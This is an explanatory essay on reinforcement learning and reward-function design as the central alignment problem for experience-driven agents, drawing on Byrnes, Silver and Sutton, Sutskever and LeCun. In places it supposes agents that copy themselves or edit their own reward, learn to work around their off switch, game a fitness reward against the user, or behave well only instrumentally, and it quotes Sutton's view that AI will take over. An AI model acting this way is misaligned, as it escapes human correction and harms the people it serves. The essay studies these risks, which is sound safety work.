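# Reward-function design as the central alignment problem for agents that learn from experience

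## How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes to get more reward later. Programs trained this way reached superhuman strength at Go in the 2010s, and developers now use the method in the later stages of training the language models behind chatbots.

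The rewards come from the reward function, a piece of code that turns whatever has happened into a number. Someone has to write this code, which is easy for a board game, because the rules already determine who has won, but much harder for a program that has to run a company or look after a patient. The difficulty matters most to researchers who expect the most capable future AI to consist of experience-driven agents, systems whose abilities come mainly from RL on their own interaction with an environment, with little or no imitation of human text. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of such agents, shares that expectation in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He argues that the wrong reward function would leave a powerful agent indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows the right one. His argument depends on what a reward changes inside an agent,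 and when.

### The agent and its return

RL theory divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything those actions affect. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Richard Sutton's lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI* treat the reward as a special part of what the agent senses, a single number that counts as good. The usual formal name for this setup is a Markov decision process, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) writes as (S, A, P, R, γ): the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each action leading from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor.

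The agent's policy, π, is a rule that takes a state and gives an action or a set of probabilities over actions. It can be a small lookup table or a neural network with billions of parameters. During training, the agent observes only how much reward followed the actions it took. It is never shown the correct action, so it must sometimes try actions that look worse to learn whether they are.

What the agent learns to increase is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

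Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The choice of discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about 35 percent as much, and one fifty steps later counts for about half a percent as much. At γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps later counts for about 60 percent as much.

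### The value function

Rewards often come late. A chess program may make forty moves before it learns whether it has won, and then it has to work out which moves helped and which hurt. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) calls this problem, known as credit assignment, a central challenge of reinforcement learning. Human players can judge their moves before the game ends. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025), the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a player who loses a piece and knows at once that the last move was bad, and that whatever led up to it was probably bad too.

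A value function does the same job inside an agent. V(s) estimates the return that the agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps to its present policy. To learn such estimates, RL exploits a simple property of the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after. Accurate values must obey the same relation on average, so a single step is enough to expose an error. Temporal-difference learning corrects the error on the spot. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it makes the update

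V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is a new estimate of the value of s, made after one more step, minus the old estimate. The step size α (alpha) sets how much of this error the update corrects. Neuroscientists have found a similar signal in the brain's dopamine cells.

In a simple example, an agent walks through a corridor of three rooms, from A to B to C, and then out of the door. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving and nothing before that. All three rooms start with a value of 0, and being outside also has a value of 0 because nothing further happens there. The example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

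| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, the steps from A to B and from B to C change no estimates, because the agent receives no reward and predicts none. Only the last step produces a reward the agent did not predict, which raises V(C) to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second pass, the agent steps from B into a room it now values at 0.5, so V(B) becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, while V(C) moves half of the remaining distance to 1 and reaches 0.75. V(A) first changes on the third pass, when it becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.225), or about 0.101. Value spreads backward from the reward by one room per pass. Rooms A and B never give any reward themselves. The agent comes to value them highly because of its estimate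 for the next room, and in A's case that estimate depends on the estimate for the room after it.

A table can hold a value for each of three rooms, but not for every chess position or every situation a household robot might meet. In larger problems, a neural network therefore computes V(s) from a description of the state. It outputs a value even for states the agent has never visited, by extrapolating from states that look similar.

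### Acting and planning

The agent in the corridor had no choices to make. When an agent does have choices, a common design called actor-critic trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). Training adjusts the actor using the critic's temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. Suppose that after the third pass the agent stands in B and can walk forward to C or back to A. Going forward gives an error of 0.9 × 0.875 − 0.45, about +0.34, and going back gives 0.9 × 0.101 − 0.45, about −0.36. Training therefore makes the forward step more probable and the backward step less probable, although neither move earned any reward.

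Some agents also have a world model, a component that predicts which state will follow a given action. The agent can use it to learn from simulated steps. After the first real pass through the corridor, V(C) is 0.5. If the agent then replays B to C and A to B in simulation, V(B) rises to 0.225 and V(A) to 0.101, which V(A) would otherwise reach only on the third pass. The agent can also use the model to look ahead before it moves, comparing the states that different courses of action would lead to. Sutton's slides present perception, policy, value functions and a transition model of this kind as the standard parts of an agent that learns from experience.

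Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built a program, AlphaZero, that combines learned values with lookahead. It starts with random settings and the rules of a game, and plays against itself. One neural network takes a position and puts out two things: a probability p for each move, and a number v that estimates the final result. A search then simulates many continuations, favoring moves that the network rates as probable and that lead to positions with high v. At the end of the game the rules supply the outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network so as to shrink

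(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here π stands for the move probabilities that the search arrived at. The first term pulls the estimate for every position toward the result that the game in fact had, so AlphaZero waits for the end of the game where temporal-difference learning would use the next estimate. The second term pulls the network's immediate guesses toward the moves that the search preferred.

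Within four hours of training, the program had overtaken Stockfish, the previous year's computer chess champion, and it lost none of the 100 games they then played. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attributed the difference to the network, which confined the search to promising lines. The quality of this kind of planner therefore depends on the learned estimates that guide it.

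z does not exist until a game ends, so during play the search has to work from v. Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), explains that actor-critic agents in general judge a plan with the learned value function. They use the reward function only after carrying out the plan, to correct their value estimates for next time.

Suppose the corridor has a side door at A that the agent has never opened. The network assigns the space behind it a value of 1.2, because the door resembles others that led somewhere good. The agent therefore expects 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 from opening the door and 0.81 from walking on to B, so it opens the door. The reward function may assign −5 to what lies behind it, but that number has no effect until the agent is inside. Correcting the agent afterward is good enough for most mistakes. Byrnes worries about plans where the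 correction comes too late, such as the agent copying itself to another machine or editing its own reward function. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where learned values fit the reward in training but diverge from it in a new situation.

An agent can sometimes calculate a reward before it acts. AlphaZero has the rules of the game, so a search that reaches checkmate can score the position exactly, and a designer could make any planner run the reward code on the states its model predicts. But outside games, that model is usually learned and makes errors. And a reward based on a patient's heart rate or a pupil's exam result requires a measurement that nobody can take until the plan has been carried out.

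### The same program with its reward reversed

Byrnes uses AlphaZero to show how much what an agent learns can depend on a line or two of code. Suppose programmers train such a system on Othello, also known as Reversi, in which players turn over each other's discs and the player with more discs at the end wins. They then swap two numbers, so that a win scores −1 and a loss scores +1, and train a second system from scratch with the same network, search and learning rule. Byrnes reasons that if the first system becomes superhuman at Othello, the second will become superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", a different game in which the player with fewer discs wins.

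This is a thought experiment, but it seems sound. If the corridor's reward changes from 1 to −1, every number in the table keeps its size and changes sign. After three passes, C has a value of −0.875 and B a value of −0.45, and an agent that could choose its moves would learn to avoid both. In Othello, reversing the reward also changes which strategies work. A disc in a corner can't be flipped, so ordinary players fight for corners. Under the reversed reward, the same fact generally makes a corner a liability, and the second system has to discover many strategies that the first never needed.

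However, the swap works only through training. If programmers reversed the sign of the reward in a system that had already mastered Othello, and allowed no further learning, it would keep playing to win because its network would still contain the old estimates. The exception would be positions close enough to the end of the game for the search to reach the last move and score it. An agent's reward function and its learned values are stored separately, and the values adjust to a change in the reward function only through further experience.

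### Learning from human text

Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, which doesn't use reward. Pretraining runs a neural network over an enormous body of human text and adjusts it, at every position, to make the word or word fragment that came next more probable. The text contains the right answer each time. Sutton distinguishes RL from supervised learning, the broader family of methods that learn from given answers, by the role of experience. Supervised learning relies on special training data, whereas RL learns from an agent's ordinary interaction with the world.

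In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes pretraining as turning observations into behavior. If the training text has the letter "a" in some context, the model learns to output "a" in that context. An agent that learns from reward has no such mechanism. Byrnes gives the example of an onlooker without social instincts that sees a man named Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream. The onlooker learns how to get ice cream and may join the queue if it already wants some, but otherwise watching Ahmed gives it no reason to. A pretrained model picks up the queuing itself, along with much of the ordinary decency found in human writing. Byrnes thinks this is a large part of why current chatbots behave as well as they do, and a reason not to expect the same from an agent trained on reward alone.

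Current language models combine the two methods. After pretraining, developers apply RL from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's judgments of the model's answers, and RL from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a calculation is right or code passes its tests. Byrnes illustrates how much each stage contributes with figures, which he admits are made up, for the probability that a model produces a difficult mathematical proof. For a network with random settings, the probability would be 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises it to 0.1 percent, human feedback to 1 percent, and verifiable rewards to 30 percent. By these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises.

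The sum is a fair way to think about where a model's ability comes from, but less so about its conduct. A model that gives a certain kind of answer 30 percent of the time behaves very differently from one that gives it 0.1 percent of the time, and RL makes that difference. The balance between pretraining and RL is also shifting. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people were posting online, developers already used more computing power for RL than for pretraining, though each long attempt yielded relatively little learning. Byrnes accepts that the rule of thumb may fail if RL grows far enough, and thinks concern about deceptive models should increase as RL does.

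RL on language models has mostly moved away from using a critic, also called a value function. According to *Le Critique* (2026), early systems trained with human feedback paired the model with a value function, usually a second copy of the model that output a single number. Many developers then turned to methods that need less computation, in which the model attempts the same problem several times and each finished attempt is graded and compared with the others. Training makes every step of an attempt more probable if the attempt scored above average, and less probable if it scored below. If one mistake in a ten-step proof gives it a below-average score, the nine sound steps therefore become less probable too.

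*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO, the leading method with a critic, to GRPO, the leading method without one, and found neither better across the board. PPO generally led when each update drew on few attempts, and GRPO often caught up or overtook it when there were many. The advantage of a critic grows as attempts become harder to collect. This is relevant to agents that learn from experience, since one that has to wait for a pupil's exam results will not get thousands of tries. Applying the finding to such agents is still an extrapolation, because the experiments with language models did not isolate the effect of longer tasks. Sutskever thought that a value function makes RL more efficient, and that anything achieved with one can also be achieved without it, only more slowly.

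GRPO trains a model without a critic, but the reward function still has no direct role when the model chooses an action. The model acts from its policy alone, and pretraining and past rewards have shaped what that policy favors. The term "learned values" means what a trained agent in fact favors when it chooses, whether or not it has a critic.

### What alignment means

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines the agent alignment problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Byrnes asks what source code you should write, and what training environments you should use, if you want an AI to be trying to do X, or to care about Y for its own sake. The two definitions differ over agents that behave well for the wrong reasons. An assistant that is honest only because it expects to be caught lying will pass any behavioral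 test it cannot distinguish from real use, but it fails Byrnes's standard because it does not care about honesty for its own sake.

Alignment here means getting an agent to pursue what its designers intend, which is closer to Byrnes's version. It is separate from how capable the agent is and whether the designers' intentions are good. The reversed Othello player is as skilled as the original, and whether it is misaligned depends only on which game its programmers wanted it to win.

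## Proposals for agents that learn from their own experience

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without training on any human games. In April 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed building general-purpose AI in a similar way. Silver had led the work on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Sutton had developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predicted that AI agents would soon learn mainly from data they generate by acting in the world, and that the amount of this data would eventually far exceed the human text used to train today's models.

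### The supposed ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton think that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields. One reason they give is that developers have already used, or soon will have used, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. They also point out that new theorems and technologies are, by definition, missing from what people have written so far. Their leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error with proof-checking software, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

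In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver adds a thought experiment about a language model released in a society that believes the earth is flat. He argues that unless the model could interact with the world, it would remain a flat-earther even if it kept improving its own code. This is persuasive for a model that only imitates, but the society's writings would also contain observations, such as sailors' reports that new stars rise as they travel south. A model rewarded for reconciling those reports might well come to treat the doctrine as doubtful, though someone would still have to make new observations to check.

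Mathematics provides a harder test of the ceiling. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In the same week, it says, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. The models behind these results were trained first on human text and then extensively with RL.

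Silver and Sutton make a cautious version of their claim, about imitation alone, and a stronger version, that RL built around human data leaves agents unable to go beyond existing human knowledge. The November proofs are strong evidence against the stronger version, at least in mathematics. They don't refute the cautious version, because nobody knows what the same models could have proved without RL. If anything, the models were trained like AlphaProof, starting from human work and then making a huge number of attempts that software can check.

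Sutton objects even to that start. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that a language model has no goal, so there is no standard by which anything it says is right. He conceded that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add learning later, but said that those who tried it got locked into their approach and lost to methods that make better use of growing computing power. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries. Five months later, that claim is hard to maintain if a language model with a proof checker attached still counts as generative AI.

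His better reply is that mathematics is a special case. He told Patel that a program can compute what follows from a step in a proof, whereas an agent has to learn what follows from an action in the physical world. That distinction is real, and it makes the ceiling claim testable, because progress should then stall in fields like medicine or materials science, where nobody can check an idea without trying it. There is still little evidence from outside mathematics. Bauschard mentions a historian who used one of OpenAI's models to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. If the attribution is right, there are discoveries to be made in existing records, but we can infer little from it about what happens once those discoveries run out.

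The dispute also matters for alignment. Byrnes attributes much of the decency of current chatbots to their imitation of human writing. Developers have less reason to abandon that imitation if language models with heavy RL can become superhuman at most things. But if Sutton is right that such models will stall, the most capable agents will be ones that were never trained to imitate human writing.

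### How the agents would differ from chatbots

Silver and Sutton describe agents that would operate over long streams of experience, act and observe through many channels besides conversation, receive rewards from their environment, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

A chatbot mostly works in short episodes, with little or nothing carried over from one conversation to the next. The agents in the proposal would keep learning for months or years. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device and adjust its advice to long-term trends. Such an agent has to accept steps that do no good now, or even some harm, for a later benefit, so its discount factor γ must be very close to 1. If the agent takes one step per day, γ must be about 0.998 for a reward a year away to count half as much as an immediate one. At one step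 per minute, it must be about 0.9999987.

The agents would also act through more than text. They could operate a computer through the same screen and mouse as people, call other programs directly, point a telescope, or run a robotic arm in a laboratory. Silver and Sutton expect such agents to find strategies that would never occur to a person.

Today's models reason in human language, which Silver and Sutton doubt is the most efficient medium for computation. They expect a system that learns how to think from experience to find better mediums, possibly ones without words. They also want agents to plan with a world model. A health assistant deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, then use any wrong predictions to improve its world model.

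### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton object to the timing of current rewards. In RL from human feedback, a rater scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. They call this human prejudgment and argue that it usually limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. In chess, for example, Sutton admires how AlphaZero sacrifices pieces for a positional advantage that helps only much later. A grandmaster scoring its moves one by one might have marked some of those sacrifices as blunders, which would have trained AlphaZero to avoid them.

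Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which are computed from the measured consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A Spanish tutor could receive its pupil's exam results as reward. An agent looking for a stronger material could get a reward based on a simulator's calculation of tensile strength or of Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness. They list dozens of other possible signals, including profit, crop yields, error rates, energy consumption and "likes".

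People can still supply a grounded reward, as long as they report a consequence of what the agent did. For example, someone can eat a cake made from the agent's recipe and say how it tasted. An expert who only reads the recipe and grades it is prejudging the result. Silver and Sutton compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though much of that experience involves humans.

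Prejudgment does limit what an agent can discover, but it also offers some protection. A doctor who reviews an assistant's advice may reject a brilliant treatment, and may also reject a lethal one before a patient takes it. A reward based on the patient's heart rate comes only after the patient has taken the treatment, which is too late to prevent the harm.

### A reward that the user can steer

Silver, Sutton and other colleagues had proposed in 2021 that maximizing a single reward in a rich enough environment could be enough to produce broad intelligence, since even a simple goal may require many skills. That would not make the agent useful, because an assistant whose reward depends only on carbon dioxide levels would not help someone learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that depends on the user's goal, which they describe as one of several possible approaches.

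The reward function in this sketch is itself a neural network. At each step it takes in the agent's interactions with the user, uₜ, and signals from the environment, eₜ, and puts out a single number:

rₜ = R(uₜ, eₜ; φ)

Here φ stands for the network's adjustable settings. If the user has asked to get fitter, the network might output some function of heart rate, sleep and steps walked, or exam results if they have asked for help with Spanish. The agent then learns by ordinary RL to increase the return from these rewards. The user reports from time to time how satisfied they are, and a second training process adjusts φ to raise that satisfaction.

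Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization. The lower level optimizes the agent's policy to earn the most reward for a given φ, and the upper level optimizes φ so that the resulting policy pleases the user most. Because the lower level runs constantly on automatic measurements and the upper level needs only occasional comments, a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning.

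Suppose the fitness reward starts out as hours of sleep plus thousands of steps walked. The agent learns that steps are easy to increase and persuades its user to take long walks at night.

| | Sleep (hours) | Steps (thousands) | Reward if sleep counts once | Reward if sleep counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 5 | 13 | 37 |
| With night walks | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |

Under the original reward, the night walks raise the score from 13 to 18, so training reinforces them. The user becomes exhausted and reports being unhappy. The upper level then quadruples the weight on sleep, so the old routine scores 37 and the night walks score 36. The agent's advice changes only gradually because its learned values still favor night walks.

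This sketch doesn't explain how the reward network would associate "help me learn Spanish" with exams before the agent has learned anything. The obvious source of that association is a model pretrained on human text. Silver and Sutton also note that one can regard the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, and the network as a means of maximizing it. The agent's goal then depends on what makes users report satisfaction, and an exhausted user might report it for many reasons besides a good night's sleep.

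### The risks and benefits they see

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their program would increase certain safety risks. An agent that pursues long-term goals on its own gives people fewer opportunities to step in, so it requires a high degree of trust. Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They expect job losses too. But they also claim three safety benefits.

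One argument for agents that keep learning is that they can adapt when the world changes. Such an agent could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic, while a fixed system would carry on as before. It could also notice that its behavior was upsetting people, and change it. It seems plausible that the agent would notice, but whether it then changes its behavior for the better depends on its reward. An agent rewarded for each sale might learn to recognize distress because distressed customers are easier to sell to. Learning to work around broken hardware also carries a risk. Being switched off can affect an agent's reward in the same way as a malfunction, so the agent might learn to work around its off switch too.

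Silver and Sutton also expect designers to correct a bad reward function as they go. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. They suggest that if the reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would lead to a change before paperclip production used up the earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and critics doubt that the corrections would always come in time.

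The last benefit is that physical experience takes time, which could slow AI self-improvement. Even an AI that designs drugs has to wait for the trials. This delay limits a single agent in one laboratory, but Sutton told Patel that digital agents can be copied, and that an agent might send a copy off to learn something and then absorb the results. A thousand copies could gather as much experience in a day as a single agent could in almost three years. Sutton also sees a danger in this, because what a copy brings back might contain hidden goals that warp the original agent. Simulation would reduce the delay further, and Silver's new company plans to rely on simulation.

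### Silver's simulations and Sutton's big world

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue RL without starting from language models. In April 2026 investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had chosen Google to supply its computing infrastructure. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

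Silver told WIRED that his agents would learn inside simulations, where they would pursue goals and collaborate with one another. He gave few details about the simulations but connected them to safety, since researchers could watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, before it has any contact with the real world. Ravi Mhatre, one of his investors, went further and suggested that Silver's approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behavior, though Byrnes holds almost exactly the opposite view.

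Watching agents in simulation is worth doing and much safer than watching them in a hospital, but good behavior in a simulation has more than one explanation. If the simulation rewards collaboration, a strong agent may treat weaker ones well because it needs their help, and stop when it no longer does. To test for this, researchers would need cases in which the weaker agents are useless or in the way. Even then, they would only learn what a given reward function leads to and would still have to find one that leads to kindness. Silver did not tell WIRED what he has in mind.

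Sutton distrusts simulations built by people. He left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His cofounder is his former student Khurram Javed. In November, Javed announced a funding round of undisclosed size, with Sequoia Capital among the lead investors (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*). Sequoia has also invested in Ineffable.

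In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton and Javed defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Every agent must therefore rely on crude approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Any simulator that people write is smaller still. When the hosts pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers had to find and fix each mismatch between the simulator and the road, and asked why the car could not do that itself. He and Sutton are happy for agents to practice in simulators, as long as the agents have learned those simulators from their own experience.

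This is a serious objection to Silver's plan as a route to general intelligence, but his plan is safer than Sutton's. Engineers can stop a simulated world and start again, while an agent of Sutton's kind learns in the real world, where its early mistakes affect real people.

It would also never stop changing. Today's networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn from one new example at a time, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers get around it by updating on large batches. Javed's example is the code editor Cursor, which improves its autocomplete model using data from many users at once, whereas he wants each user to be able to teach their own copy. Oak Lab's remedy first gives each weight its own step size α, which the system also learns, instead of using one α for the whole network. Most of these step sizes stay tiny, which protects what the network has already learned.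 The network also keeps receiving new units with random settings, so that it can keep forming new concepts.

In 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already powerful enough for their agents. By the time Oak Lab opened, Sutton was calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder. Lifelong learning from a single stream is still a research project. If it succeeds, it will change what a safety test can establish. A developer can test a language model, freeze its weights and release the same model that passed, but an Oak agent's learned values could keep changing after any test. Sutton told Sequoia that his greatest ambition is a mind that keeps itself coherent as it learns, instead of "drifting off into crazy land". He was talking about knowledge, but a designer would also want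 an agent's values to stay coherent as it learns.

Sutton has said little about which goals such agents should have. When Patel asked what the reward function of a general agent would be, he answered that it is arbitrary. For a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. He would add a component that rewards the agent for understanding its environment better. Patel then suggested giving AIs robust, prosocial values, as parents try to do with children, and Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He did endorse one principle, that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people.

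Sutton is reluctant because he believes that AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably take over from humanity as it is now. His reasons are that nobody controls the world as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works and surpass the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain power. He considers it somewhat aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants. But if that succession is coming, the choice of reward function matters more, because the agents' goals would shape everything after it. Even his principle of voluntary change would need to be part of those goals.

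### Built-in drives

Sutskever, who cofounded Safe Superintelligence, also expects AI to learn on the job. He told Patel that he imagines something like an exceptionally bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and goes out to learn a profession, so deployment would involve a period of trial and error. He is interested in value functions partly for reasons of efficiency.

Sutskever also recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions. To Sutskever, this suggests that evolution hard-coded emotions that adjust the human value function, and that people can't function well without them. He is impressed that such simple mechanisms still work in a world so different from the one they evolved in, though they sometimes fail, as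 hunger does where food is abundant. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence. Sutskever's use of "value function" also tends to blur a distinction, because a drive that evolution built in is closer to a reward function than to a learned estimate of future reward.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew that distinction sharply in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His proposed agent tries to keep a cost low instead of a reward high, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed. The cost of a state s has two parts:

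C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is hard-wired and contains the agent's basic drives, which learning can't alter. For a robot, these might include something like pain when a joint is overloaded and hunger when the battery runs low. LeCun also suggests social drives, such as enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant. The trainable critic (TC) learns from remembered episodes to predict how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later. When the agent plans, it uses a world model to predict the results of different actions and looks for those with the lowest total cost.

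This design has an advantage over the actor-critic agents that worry Byrnes. Its planner applies the intrinsic cost to imagined states, so the agent can reject a harmful plan before trying it if the world model predicts the harm and the intrinsic cost registers it. However, the intrinsic cost, which is fixed, covers only the states the agent imagines in detail. Beyond those, the agent relies on the critic, which is learned from experience and can be wrong about unfamiliar situations.

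Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had left the hardest part unspecified. LeCun names drives that would make an agent kind, but nobody knows how to write them as code. A sensor can measure overload on a joint. But to make a robot find a person's pain unpleasant, a programmer would have to locate the concept "this person is in pain" inside a world model that the robot built for itself, where the concept has no label and its representation may change as the robot keeps learning.

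## The claim that alignment reduces to choosing the reward

Silver and Sutton, LeCun and Byrnes disagree about a great deal, but they all rely on the reward function, or a cost that does the same job, to make an agent behave well. This view can easily lead to the claim that alignment reduces to choosing that function. The strong version of the claim is that the right reward function is sufficient, so any capable agent trained on it will be aligned. The weak version is that the reward function is the main means designers have of aligning an agent, and the part of the problem they have neglected most.

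Few researchers state the strong version of the claim, though some plans rely on it. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from people's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it, so the agent has to learn whatever it needs to know about people's wishes through the reward. Silver and Sutton also treat misalignment as a fault in the reward, which they expect user feedback to expose and correct.

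Byrnes holds the weak version. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls reward functions a tiny part of the source code with a massive influence on what an AI ends up doing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page RL textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from innate drives far more than the drives themselves. But he warns that "a great many other things" could go wrong, and he allows that there may be no reward function that makes an agent care about people.

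The strong version needs five premises:

1. A reward function can express what people want.
2. Training makes an agent want whatever earns reward.
3. Designers can find the right reward function.
4. They can fix their mistakes in time.
5. Little else shapes the agent's aims.

In goal misgeneralization, premise 2 fails. Premise 3 fails in the case of the fitness assistant that sent its user out walking at night, and premise 4 made up for that failure only because the exhausted user could still complain.

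The weak version can hold despite such failures. For instance, if nobody can find the right reward function, that is a reason to work harder on finding it. But if rewards could not express what people want, or if an agent's aims came mostly from something other than reward, a field of reward function design would be a mistake. Both versions therefore depend on premises 1 and 5.

### The reward hypothesis

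Premise 1 has a long history in RL. In 2004, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. He expected people to object that one number from outside the mind seems too small, and even demeaning, to account for goals like raising a family or saving the planet. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Researchers have made progress by choosing a precise meaning and proving what follows from it.

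A later hypothesis with a similar name addresses a different question, how a single reward might produce broad intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imagined agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, the agent might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation that collects pebbles. Silver, Singh and colleagues conclude that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward.

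If so, an agent with a badly chosen reward would be as clever as one with a good reward, and the designer could not tell from its competence that anything was wrong. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the AI that turns everything into paperclips. They also complain that *Reward is enough* calls for building general AI without suggesting what reward would suit people.

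### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the reward hypothesis mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer who can communicate a task to an agent only through rewards. The designer may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. The rewards must be Markov, which means that they depend only on the latest step. For each way of defining a task, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

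A case with two states shows why. An agent alternates between a left room and a right room, whichever button it presses, and each room has a red button and a green one. The designer wants the agent to press the same color in both rooms but doesn't mind which color. (Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, where the colors have to differ.) The reward must therefore make red–red and green–green optimal and the two mixed policies worse.

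The buttons don't affect where the agent goes, so the rewards from the left room enter the return with a fixed total weight, w_L, and those from the right room with a fixed weight, w_R. The four policies have these values:

V(red, red) = w_L·r(L, red) + w_R·r(R, red)

V(green, green) = w_L·r(L, green) + w_R·r(R, green)

V(red, green) = w_L·r(L, red) + w_R·r(R, green)

V(green, red) = w_L·r(L, green) + w_R·r(R, red)

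The values of the two matching policies add up to the four weighted rewards, each counted once. So do the values of the two mixed policies:

V(red, red) + V(green, green) = V(red, green) + V(green, red)

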